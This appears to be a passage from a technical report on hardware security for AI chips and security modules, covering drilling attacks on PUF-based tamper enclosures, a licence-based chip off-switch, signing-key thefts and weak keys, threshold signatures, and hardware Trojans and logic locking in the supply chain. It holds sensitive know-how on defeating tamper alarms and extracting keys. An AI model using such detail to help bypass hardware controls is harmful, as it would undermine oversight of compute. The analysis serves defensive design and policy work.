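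### Attacks on the published cover

The researchers then damaged several covers and counted how many of the 128 numbers had changed too much to give the right label. An attacker would have to guess the right label for each of these numbers. The table converts the count into bits at 3.46 bits per label.

| Damage | Numbers changed | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, one cover | 127 | about 439 bits |
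| 0.3 mm hole, another cover | 47 | about 163 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, expected minimum | 23 | about 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | about 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | about 28 bits |

Unrepaired holes destroyed enough of the key to make guessing impractical. After repairs, an attacker had to guess only 28 bits, or about 270 million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. Immler and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary circuit-board technology could do no better, and suggested materials that would be harder to repair.

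The cover would still have detected both repaired attacks, because a separate measurement of the total capacitance showed a clear change. But that measurement protects the device by triggering an alarm, and an adversary with the full design knows how the alarm works and can look for a way to suppress it. The protection from the lost labels doesn't depend on the alarm, because they stay lost even if the adversary suppresses it.

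The researchers had some advantages over a full-design adversary. They positioned the small repaired hole using that cover's measured values, which the design files do not contain. For the larger hole, they did some of the hardest work before assembling the device. They could also switch off countermeasures at will. But they lacked some tools that a rich attacker would have. They could not test whether an attacker could patch a damaged cover with material from another, although they thought differences between production batches would make this reasonably difficult.

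They also X-rayed the mesh in two and three dimensions. The images clearly showed the regular pattern of conductors, but the researchers could not work out any of the capacitances from them. This supports the design's premise that the layout is easy to discover and the secret lies in variations too small for the scanner to measure usefully.

The tests covered only the top of the enclosure, without the potting compound, and considered only holes of at least 0.3 mm. The study did not examine the seam that joins the cover to the circuit board. The researchers aimed for security comparable to the second-highest FIPS level. They also assumed an attacker with limited prior knowledge, and wrote that a real product would include further obfuscation to increase the attacker's uncertainty. So even researchers who published their enclosure design expected manufacturers to keep some details secret, though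 the key did not depend on those details.

### How much variation an enclosure needs

The error-correcting code can help an attacker, since it can repair damage from an attack as well as errors from noise. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* proposes a code that uses the difference between the two. Its designers simulated how temperature, noise and a drilling attack each change the labels, then built the secret from positions that the device can recover reliably but an attacker with a damaged cover cannot. Positions that he could also recover carry random data, so reading them doesn't help him.

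In the simulation, the code produced a 306-bit secret and left the attacker with about 100 bits to guess. The device failed to recover the secret between one and four times in a million, depending on the decoder. The code works between +5 °C and +35 °C, which suits a data centre better than a vehicle or a missile.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, assumed a stronger attacker. They assumed that he knows exactly which measurements his hole has destroyed, because the layout is identical in every device, and that he can read all the others as well as the device can. Only the destroyed measurements remain secret. If a hole destroys 23 of 128 measurements, each worth three bits, no code can leave him with more than 69 bits to guess.

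Maringer and Hiller calculated how many measurements an enclosure would need to give 128-bit security against such an attacker. If the attack destroyed 18% of them, the minimum was 459 with eight intervals per measurement, and about 1,400 would be enough with a suitable choice of intervals. The 2019 cover had 128 measurements. If the attack destroyed only 10%, the minimum rose to 850. At either minimum, the attack destroys about 83 to 85 measurements. A designer therefore needs a mesh in which even a small hole destroys many measurements, because adding measurements that the hole leaves intact is not enough.

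The analysis also showed that some earlier schemes could not reach their intended security without leaking information through the helper data. Because others had published the measurements and the method, the researchers could find this problem without buying or drilling anything. The result also shows that a design can be safe to publish in principle and still have too little randomness in practice.

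Maringer and Hiller assumed, without testing it, that an attacker with better equipment, who could measure the capacitances without noise, would have to destroy twice as much of the foil to get access. Under that assumption, about 1,400 measurements were enough against this attacker too. They recommended further hardware protection against noise-free measurement by an attacker.

*PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (Huber, Sedlmaier and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer demonstrator with a more flexible foil and a smaller measuring circuit. The foil wraps around the electronics to create a secure compartment for satellite-navigation equipment. The demonstrator shows that the technology can fit into a working system, but does not show that it can resist a determined attacker.

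No published test shows that any enclosure, with or without a battery, can resist a state. Immler and colleagues used workshop tools and equipment for inspecting circuit boards, and the later security figures come from simulations and calculations. Petrie and Aarne's view that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures is a judgement, not a test result.

### Why a random secret does less to control behaviour

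An attacker who wants to run an AI chip without its checks may not need the key that a PUF enclosure protects, so the designer has to make the chip depend on that key. For example, the designer can encrypt the firmware so that only the undamaged enclosure can unlock it.

Petrie and Aarne point out that although each device's enclosure has its own secret, the firmware it protects is the same in every chip. An attacker therefore needs only one unencrypted copy to use all the chips whose enclosures he has broken, and a single dishonest employee of the chip's maker could leak it. Encrypting settings that the maker tunes for each chip would help only if the attacker could not tune them himself.

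A PUF may also act too slowly to stop an attack on a running device. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key could take seconds, while active sensors can respond within about a millisecond. Immler and colleagues' cover was faster, taking about 38 milliseconds for a full measurement, or 384 when the device averaged ten readings to reduce noise. They added continuous checks while the device was running and its keys were in ordinary memory, but these checks are also alarms that an adversary with the full design can study.

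### An off-switch made of thousands of checks

Petrie proposes a different way to control a chip's behaviour without hiding the design. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and would stop that operation unless an authoriser had recently given permission. The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries.

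Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, and the block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The block stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence is useless because it applies to a different number. Even after 36 trillion licences, a new 128-bit number has only about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one.

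A block in the main design stores no secret, so an attacker cannot extract one from it. The important secret is the authoriser's private key, which is kept elsewhere. The blocks would also take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

An attacker with the full layout would know where every block is, but would still have to alter thousands of them without damaging the operations they control. If each alteration independently had a 99.9% chance of being safe, he would succeed with all of 1,000 blocks about 37% of the time, and with all of 10,000 about 0.005% of the time. Petrie observes that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

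The calculation fails if one flaw affects every block. A mistake in the signature check, a predictable source of random numbers or a route through the chip that avoids the blocks would let an adversary get past 10,000 blocks as easily as 10. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout and combining blocks of several designs. Some would use stored counters instead of random numbers, and others would use different cryptography or none.

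These alternatives reintroduce secrets on the chip. In the version without cryptography, for example, a block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After five years, an adversary would know about half the bits. Guessing the rest of a licence would then take about 33 million attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. Petrie suggests giving each block its own secret, so that extracting one block's secret would not unlock the others.

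The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion and no state backing that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession is a more ambitious goal. The off-switch is still a proposal with no test results from a working chip, so its resistance to physical attack is an estimate. The cover's designers had at least tested theirs by drilling into it. Petrie expects that designing the off-switch into new chips and replacing old ones would take years.

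### How much each defence loses

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. They assume that the attacker has the full design but no keys, and that the device otherwise works as its designers intended.

| Defence | What the design gives away | What the attacker must still do on each device | Loss when the design is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor whose threshold leaves room for an attack | How far he can go without an alarm | Stay within the limits of all the sensors | Large |
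| Battery-backed monitor that expects the same value in every unit | What an undamaged mesh looks like to the monitor | Reach the right place and imitate that value while the monitor runs | Large |
| Disabling mechanism with one trigger or power source | Which part to isolate | Isolate it before it acts | Large to moderate |
| Mesh with the same layout in every unit | The best spot and what lies below it | Get through without a detectable change | Moderate |
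| Key erasure with several independent triggers | The triggers, the signal paths and the delay | Prevent or outrun every trigger | Moderate |
| Mesh with a layout that varies between units | The materials and general pattern | Find the conductors again and get through | Small to moderate |
| Sensor whose threshold rules out the attack | The exact threshold | Find another method | Small |
| Thousands of independent security blocks | The position and logic of every block | Alter thousands of blocks without damaging the chip | Small if no flaw is common to all the blocks; untested |
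| Key derived from the enclosure's random variation | The layout, measuring circuit and error correction | Get in while destroying too little of the key to matter | Small if the enclosure has enough variation |
| Shared firmware encrypted with such a key | How the chip unlocks its firmware | Break the enclosure and supply an unencrypted copy | Small, but one leaked copy serves for every chip |

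## Which keys must stay secret and who should hold them

If an attacker may have the full design, a device's security depends on keys that are not in the design files. Some of these keys never enter the device. In the example of the simplified IBM 4758, the maker could build an excellent enclosure and still lose control of every card if someone stole a key from an office computer.

### What a thief could do with each key

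The card signs its attestations with its per-device key, and the maker uses a certifying key to sign the certificate that vouches for the card. The maker also has a firmware-signing key, because the card installs only firmware the maker has signed. Some devices also contain a shared secret. Revoking a key means declaring it invalid, which works only if everyone who relies on the key finds out.

| Key | Where it is | What a thief can do with it | What the maker must do after a loss |
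|---|---|---|---|
| Per-device key | In one device | Sign attestations in that device's name | Revoke one certificate and replace the device |
| Certifying key | With the maker | Pass off any computer as a genuine device | Revoke the key and issue new certificates for every device it certified |
| Firmware-signing key | With the maker | Install his own firmware on any device of that model | Switch the devices to another key, if they can accept one |
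| Shared secret | In every device, and usually with the maker | Anything that any of the devices can do with it | Change it in every device, if that is possible |

A thief with the certifying key can generate a key pair on a laptop, sign a certificate for it and produce attestations that look as valid as a real card's, all without having a card. With the firmware-signing key, he can sign his own firmware, which could make other people's genuine cards sign false attestations without anyone opening the case. Many devices refuse firmware with a lower version number than the one they have, but the thief can choose a higher number.

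### Individual keys and master keys

The EU's smartcard rules show how much depends on whether devices share a secret. They generally award no exploitation points once an attack has revealed a master key, because, according to ENISA, the attacker's instructions can include the key itself.

Suppose an attack scores 22 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. If every card has its own key, the total is 32 and the card earns a "high" rating. If the attack yields a master key, the total is 22 and the rating falls to "enhanced-basic", although the chip and its sensors are the same.

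Whether a key works for one card or all of them affects the attacker's reward even more than it affects the rating. If extracting a key costs $50,000 and each of 100,000 cards gives access to $200, a thief who extracts one card's key loses $49,800. A master key extracted for the same $50,000 could give him access to up to $20 million.

How long an attack takes also matters. ENISA gives the example of an online system that cancels a card's individual keys within days of a customer reporting the card lost. An attacker who needs a week to extract those keys gains nothing. But if the card also contains system-wide keys that remain useful after the issuer blocks it, an attack could be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests treating an attack as impractical only if it takes about three to five years, the usual lifetime of a generation of cards.

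The example with individual keys depends on the customer reporting the loss, which an owner attacking his own device will not do. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any chip that stops sending it. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on making chip supply chains trustworthy, similarly proposes requiring devices to sign a new random challenge every few minutes or hours. An attack that takes a device offline for longer would make it miss a challenge. However, ordinary network failures also cause missed challenges, and some attacks can read a key while the device keeps working. Frequent signing may even help such attacks by giving the attacker more signatures to measure.

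Unencrypted firmware is also a shared secret, even though it isn't a key. Petrie and Aarne warn that one employee could leak it. Nobody could revoke it after a leak. Their design for linking chips in a data centre has a smaller shared secret. Each chip encrypts what it sends with a single temporary key and gives that key to all the recipients. Anyone who breaks into one recipient could then read that sender's messages to the others or forge new ones.

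### When one device's key gives access to much more

Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a stolen key only if other systems restrict what any one device can access. In 2025 the research lab Security Explorations extracted the private key from an eSIM chip made by Kigen. An eSIM stores phone subscriptions as software profiles, which operators encrypt for the chip that will use them. According to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, that one key was enough to download and decrypt profiles from operators including AT&T, Vodafone, Orange and China Mobile.

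The researchers downloaded only profiles they had bought, and they did not expect the key to work for profiles other customers had already installed. But the profiles contained secrets belonging to the operators, which had relied on the chip to protect them. In a test on Orange's network in Poland, the researchers copied a profile onto a second card and received the calls and text messages meant for the first.

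Kigen and Security Explorations disagree about how many devices were at risk. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) maintains that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable, because many cannot enter the test mode that the attack used or do not have that mode's publicly known keys. The industry has since restricted the test profiles. Where it still allows applications to be installed remotely, it has made the profiles' keys random and confidential. Security Explorations considers the underlying software flaws more important and thinks they could affect all of Kigen's eSIM products.

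Kigen told Security Explorations that it had distributed a patch to millions of eSIMs. A patch does not cancel a key that someone has already extracted, and the certificate for the extracted key was valid for 100 years. Security Explorations did not know whether Kigen had revoked any certificates. Revoking the certificates of all the vulnerable chips would mean issuing millions of new ones and installing each on the right chip. Security Explorations also found a key shared by Kigen chips sold under different brands, and three secret keys in the firmware that an attacker could read after breaking into a chip.

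Server processors have a similar problem. Many contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can attest to the software running in it. In September 2025 researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack that extracted an attestation key from an Intel server. The attack took less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The researchers used that one machine's key to join the test network of a blockchain project, Secret Network, which then sent them a secret shared by all its members.

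A second attack, TEE.fail, extended the result in October 2025 to newer servers, including every Intel processor with TDX protection since the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable. SC Media reported that the extracted keys could also defeat Nvidia's protections for confidential work on its AI chips, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a mitigation. These processors were never meant to withstand such attacks. Bellemare (2024) points out in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that makers of commercial trusted execution environments do not claim to protect against someone with physical access. Users who rely on these processors' attestations to guard against a dishonest owner are therefore relying on a key that the owner can extract.

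### Who could have kept a copy of a device's key

Someone may also have copied the key before the customer received the device. Flashbots notes that as many as ten parties may handle a chip after fabrication, during steps such as packaging and testing. An inspector may be able to find a hardware Trojan (a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture) because it is physically present, but a chip whose key was copied can look exactly like one whose key is safe. The maker therefore has to create the key in a way that prevents copying.

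| How the device gets its key | Who could have a copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker generates the key and injects it | The maker, and anyone who has broken into its computers | The maker cannot prove that it deleted its copy |
| A random-number generator on the chip creates it | Anyone who read the chip's memory before its protections were active | The key stays in memory, where an attacker may be able to read it |
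| A PUF derives it from manufacturing variation | Anyone who read the PUF's output before its protections were active | The output is noisy, and its resistance to attack needs more study |

Injecting a key into a chip is common because it is simple, but Flashbots rejects it outright. If the chip generates its own key instead, designers can wire the key storage so that only the random-number generator can write to it. An inspector can also sample the generator's output to check that it looks random.

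Bellemare is less satisfied with this method because the chip usually stores the key in fuses, and an attacker may be able to see under a microscope which ones have blown. He prefers a PUF, which derives the key from physical variations that the maker can't predict or control, so the chip doesn't have to store it. Flashbots would use both methods. With a random-number generator, the chip can create its key after it reaches the customer, so nobody who handled it on the way could have learned the key. The PUF would provide a second key that an attacker would also have to extract.

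Creating a chip's key after the chip leaves the factory has a drawback that gets little attention in either source. The maker has to certify the key remotely, so it needs a way to tell that the request comes from a genuine chip. The obvious way is to give the chip an earlier key, but somebody in the supply chain could have copied that key.

Whoever holds the certifying key can certify a device that does not exist, however well the real devices' keys are generated. Several independent records would make this easier to detect. For chips that must serve rival parties, Petrie and Aarne suggest that everyone who monitors the manufacturing publish a table of the devices' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the tables, which would not include a key generated on a laptop for a nonexistent device.

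### Two losses in October 2026

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. To check that a wallet is genuine, the owner scans a code on Keystone's website, and the wallet decrypts the code with a built-in key. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that an attacker obtained this key through a flaw in a monitoring tool on the company's website. Anyone with the key could build counterfeit wallets that passed the check and use them to steal buyers' money.

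The wallets store the key in memory that can be written only once, so Keystone could not replace it in devices it had already made. It decided to destroy 18,835 unsold wallets and give new ones a different key. The theft did not expose the owners' own keys, and Keystone had not reported any counterfeits. It told customers they could trust a wallet that had passed the check and had arrived before 20 October, the day Keystone discovered the intrusion. But The Hacker News points out that the company had not said when the attacker first got in, so the advice is sound only if no counterfeits reached customers before that date.

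Keystone's firmware is open source, but keeping it secret would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker did not need to study it. The damage came from putting the same key in many devices and leaving a copy that an attacker could reach through the website. If each wallet had generated its own private key, the website would have needed only the corresponding public keys, which are useless for making counterfeits.

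The other loss involved eMudhra, a certificate authority. Such companies certify the identity of websites, much as the maker of the example device certifies its cards, and computers and phones come with a list of trusted authorities. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) shows that anyone could work out eight of the company's private certifying keys from its public certificates. An attacker could have used these keys to impersonate any website or service.

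eMudhra had generated these keys so badly that nobody had to steal them. Each should have been a random 384-bit number, but Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, explains that the first 376 bits were all zero. That left only eight bits, or at most 255 possible keys, and one of the keys was the number 4. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that recovering them took less than a second. The certificates had existed for about 18 months.

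Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft blocked the certificates between 17 and 20 October, and eMudhra revoked them. This protected people who used the major browsers. But many other programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked, and they will trust these until they receive a software update. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* puts the number of older devices and software installations that may be vulnerable in the billions. Mangum thinks the simplest devices, those built around microcontrollers, probably escaped the direct effects.

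As a further safeguard, the major browsers accept a website's certificate only if it appears in a public log. The logs contained no certificates issued with the eight keys, so attackers could not have used the keys against those browsers, even before anyone discovered the problem. The maker of a security module could adopt the same safeguard by publicly logging every device certificate and firmware update, and having devices and customers reject anything not in the log. A thief or dishonest insider who misused a signing key would then have to leave a public record.

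### The maker, the owner or a government

A maker that holds its signing keys alone can release an urgent patch within hours. But a single theft, dishonest employee or secret government order is enough for the keys to be misused. Customers also have little chance of finding out, because a signature proves that someone approved an update, but there is no comparable proof that they didn't approve another. Petrie and Aarne think that proving this would require hardware-backed evidence from every device containing the private key.

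Owners should hold the keys that protect their own interests. A bank, for example, has a strong incentive to guard the keys that encrypt its customers' PINs. But if a device is supposed to check on its owner, someone else should hold the key. If the owner of an AI chip had its firmware-signing key, he could install firmware that leaves out the checks.

A government could hold keys for devices that enforce its laws. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator or the maker issue periodic licences, like those for Petrie's off-switch, and that each licence specify the oldest firmware version that may run, so a regulator could force owners to install an update. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update for up to three months, but shorter licences mean more work for everyone. The regulator could also shut down every chip by withholding licences, and a foreign buyer is unlikely to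 accept that.

### Requiring three signatures out of five

Requiring several key holders to approve each update avoids relying on any one of them. For example, the maker, two governments, a testing laboratory and an association of owners could each hold a signing key, and the device could require three of the five signatures. In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne outline, the device stores the five public keys and computes a short fingerprint of the update. It checks each signature against the fingerprint, ignores unknown or repeated signers, and installs the update once it has counted three valid signatures.

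In threshold signing, the device needs only one public key, because the five parties hold shares of a single private key. The underlying idea comes from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the secret number 7, for example, one can choose a random curve that starts at 7, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

and give the five parties its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points determine a curve of this kind. The first three parties can therefore calculate its starting value:

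*f*(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two points are not enough, because many curves with different starting values pass through them. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

In threshold signing, each party computes part of the signature from its own share of the key, so no one has to reassemble the key, which would let them keep it. The parties must also create the shares jointly, because anyone who generated the whole key and handed out the shares could have kept a copy.

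The number of required signatures affects the risks of misuse and deadlock. The table assumes that each holder, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of losing its key or share to a thief and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the holders cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
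| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five holders is better on both counts than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five signatures makes theft very unlikely to succeed but lets any one holder block everything, even by accident. The figures are too optimistic if the holders are not independent. One flaw could expose all five keys if the holders store them in the same model of HSM, and three allied governments could act together.

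Professional cryptographers have fallen into this kind of deadlock. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes an online election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results. The system needed all three parts, so when one trustee lost his, nobody could decrypt the votes. The association decided to require two of the three parts in the new election, which Turner reported was to run from 21 November to 20 December. The mistake delayed the result by about a month. A similar delay in approving a security patch would leave every device exposed.

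Holders who are willing to sign still need time to examine an update. If the five take 2, 3, 6, 10 and 30 days, a device that requires three signatures can install the update after six days. Requiring only one signature would shorten the wait to two days, and requiring all five would lengthen it to 30. Petrie and Aarne propose different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within agreed limits. They also consider a permanent minimum set of rules that no later vote could revoke, to protect owners from excessive restrictions. But if someone found a security flaw in that minimum set, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation.

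Multiple signers can recover from the theft of one key. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, an update can change the list of approved signers. If a thief steals one of the five keys, the other four holders can replace it, and the thief cannot stop them. If the device trusts only one key, a thief who steals it has the same powers as the maker and could install firmware that locks the maker out.

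### When secret keys can replace a secret design

For a bank that uses the example device, keys can provide most of the protection that makers expect from a secret design. The bank already trusts the maker to sign firmware, each card generates its own key, and the bank can stop trusting a card within days of noticing that it is missing. The enclosure therefore has to protect a missing card's key only until the bank cancels that key. If the drawing leaks, the maker loses some of its safety margin, but the keys in the bank's other cards stay secret.

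This does not work for a device with a permanent shared secret. Anyone with Keystone's leaked key could counterfeit its wallets without attacking a real one. A maker that publishes its design but relies on such a key has replaced one secret it cannot change with another, and the key is much easier to copy. Publishing a design also does not make up for poorly generated keys, since eMudhra's customers were using well-studied public algorithms.

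Keeping the keys secret does not settle who can be trusted with them if the chip's owner and the key holder are rivals. A state could read every design file of an AI chip, but whoever can sign new firmware could still change how the chip behaves. If firmware needed signatures from three of five key holders, the state would not have to trust any single holder. It would still have to trust that no three will conspire against it, that at least three will approve a necessary repair, and that the chip in its data centre really checks the signatures.

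## Whether the manufactured chip matches the design

A chip checks signatures the way its design specifies only if the factory built it from that design. Most companies that design chips do not own a factory, so they send their design files to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies.

### From source code to sealed device

Engineers first write a logic description, which is source code that defines what the circuit does. Software converts it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software then places the gates and routes the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer onto silicon. After fabrication, the chips are tested and packaged. The device maker then mounts a chip on a circuit board and seals it inside the enclosure.

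*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) traces who holds the design as it moves through the supply chain. Some designers do every step up to the layout themselves, and others give their source code or netlist to an external design house.

| Step | Who sees the design | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Logic description | The designer, and suppliers of bought-in components for their own parts | Any function of the chip |
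| Netlist | The designer or an external design house | Gates and connections |
| Layout | The designer or design house, then the foundry | Gates, connections and their positions |
| Masks | The foundry and any separate mask maker | Shapes in any layer |
| Fabrication | The foundry | Materials, including the chemical treatment of single transistors |
| Testing and packaging | The testing and packaging firms, in part | Which chip goes into the package |
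| Enclosure | The device maker | Which chip goes into the device, and the mesh around it |

A hardware Trojan could disable a chip on command or leak its secrets. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported one in the wild, although researchers had shown that even basic tools were enough to insert one.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), treats the designer as more dangerous than the foundry. A designer knows the circuit well enough to make the Trojan respond only to a very rare input, which testers are unlikely to try. A foundry has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to notice it. On the paper's relative scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who combines the components) and foundry rates 10. It rates 8 without the foundry and 6 without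 the designer.

Packaging adds a simpler risk, because the buyer can't see what is inside. While investigating a faulty batch, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang opened a number of memory cards sold as the same brand's 2 GB product. Huang (2023) reports in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that the chips inside varied greatly.

A maker can hide a chip's design from the public but not from the foundry, which needs the layout to make the chip. For the example device, the simplified IBM 4758, the foundry would have the processor's layout but would not need the drawing of the mesh or the evaluation findings. A customer also can't tell from a published design whether their chip matches it, since someone may have changed the files, the masks or the chip itself.

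### Locking a design against its manufacturer

Logic locking is meant to let a foundry make a chip without learning how it works. The designer adds gates that each take one bit of a secret key as an extra input. An XOR gate, for example, passes a signal through unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. With the wrong key, the chip gives wrong results. The designer has the key loaded after fabrication, so the foundry has the complete layout but not the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should be secure against an enemy in this position, who knows everything about it except the key.

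Early versions of the scheme were weaker than a good cipher because an attacker didn't have to try every key. An attacker with the locked netlist and a working chip to compare it with can use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to rule out many wrong keys at once. If each comparison eliminated half of the remaining keys, 128 comparisons would be enough to find a 128-bit key.

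According to Rekhi and colleagues, the best-known solver attack also needs to read the chip's internal state through its scan chain, wiring that designers add for testing. Other versions need only the ordinary inputs and outputs. Designers responded with schemes that provably resist solvers. But Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia (2026) note in *CIPHR* that these schemes remain vulnerable to attacks that analyse the locked circuit's structure, sometimes with machine learning.

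This attack requires a working chip, so a foundry can't run it on a new closed design until somebody has unlocked a finished one. By then it is too late to alter the first batch, but the foundry can buy a chip once the product is on sale and use what it learns to alter later batches.

A published design removes even this delay. Baehr, Hepp and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open Source Hardware Design and Hardware Reverse Engineering* that an attacker can use the design in place of a working chip, and so begin before the product exists. They tested this with two teams who started from the same open source code but used different software and cell libraries to turn it into netlists. One team locked parts of a processor and of an AES encryption circuit. The other used the published code to work out what the locked parts did, and recovered the key for one part of the AES circuit. Baehr and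 colleagues also warn that a saboteur may not need the key, because inserting some Trojans requires only knowing where a few control wires are.

An attacker may also read the key directly from the chip. Keshavarz and Holcomb (2017) warn in *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* that keys in flash memory or antifuses can be read this way even when the chip has no power.

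Researchers have proposed hiding a key in memory cells whose transistors differ slightly in the voltage at which they switch on. A large difference makes a cell reliable but easier for an attacker to measure, so they used small differences and an error-correcting code. In one version, each block of 255 cells yields 131 bits of key and tolerates 18 wrong cells. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows everything except which transistors differ. The foundry has to create those differences, so this method can hide a key from customers but not from the manufacturer. The key is also the same in every chip of that design.

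### What CIPHR adds

Redaction goes further than locking by leaving part of the circuit out of the design that the foundry receives. The designer replaces the sensitive gates with programmable blocks, and a file called a bitstream, which serves as the key, later sets each block's function. A block with two inputs can perform any of 16 functions, and one with four inputs any of 65,536, so the layout alone does not show which function the designer chose.

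However, the fixed wiring around the blocks can reveal the function. An attacker with a library of known designs can look for one whose structure resembles the redacted circuit. CIPHR, a redaction method from the University of Florida, is meant to prevent this by randomly varying the sizes of the blocks and adding dummy inputs, blocks and connections. Dasgupta and colleagues take their goal from cryptography, where an attacker who sees two encrypted messages should do at most negligibly better than chance at telling which is which.

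The researchers tested CIPHR on six open-source circuits with an average of about 7,700 cells, and redacted each one completely. Redacted versions of the same circuit had almost no measurable similarity. An earlier method, EvoLUTe, produced similarity scores 10 to 20 times higher, although the researchers had to imitate it with another tool because they did not have the original.

The protection's average overhead was 5.9 to 9.2 times the original area and 14.6 to 23.3 times the original power, depending on the settings. Without the random changes, it was 3.4 times the area and 8.2 times the power. A designer would probably redact only a small part of a chip. If that part took up 1% of the area, an overhead of 5.9 times would enlarge the whole chip by about 6%.

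CIPHR's results do not show that the key is the only thing a designer needs to keep secret. The tests measured resistance to structural comparison but left out solver-based attacks, which Dasgupta and colleagues plan to study. The researchers also assumed that other measures would protect the bitstream, though they acknowledge that probing and measurements of a running chip can threaten it. Bitstreams averaged between 52,000 and 82,000 bits, but the researchers caution that security against solvers does not grow exponentially with length.

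If every chip of a model uses the same bitstream, a leak from any customer's device would reveal the missing logic to the foundry. Redaction is most useful for hiding logic from a foundry while it makes the first chips, and less useful for a product that stays in production for years.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Hiding the design makes a targeted Trojan harder to insert, but doesn't help a customer find out whether a chip contains one. An inspector can find out more by comparing the chip with its layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on chips from four manufacturing generations in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Engineers name these generations by a length in nanometres, and a lower number means smaller, more densely packed circuits.

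Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers already had the finished chips, so they could not insert Trojans into them. Instead, one team member altered the design files, and the others looked for differences without knowing what or where they were. For each chip, the team member changed ten standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a layout. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the altered file had only filler, and in six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

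The inspectors removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with others that had the same label.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
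| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |
| **Total** | **3,410,580** | **16 of 16** | **21 of 24** | **517** | **146 hours** |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells.

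The inspected areas measured about 1 to 2 square millimetres, while the largest AI chips cover around 800. At the speed of the 28 nm test, imaging one such chip would take about 30,000 hours, or more than three years on one microscope. Faster microscopes exist, but the newest chips also have much smaller features.

### Cells that look alike

An inspector can detect a Trojan by finding any one of its cells. If each of five replaced cells had a 50% chance of escaping notice, and the chances were independent, all five would escape about 3% of the time. But the team chose cells to replace at random in 2023, which a saboteur would not do.

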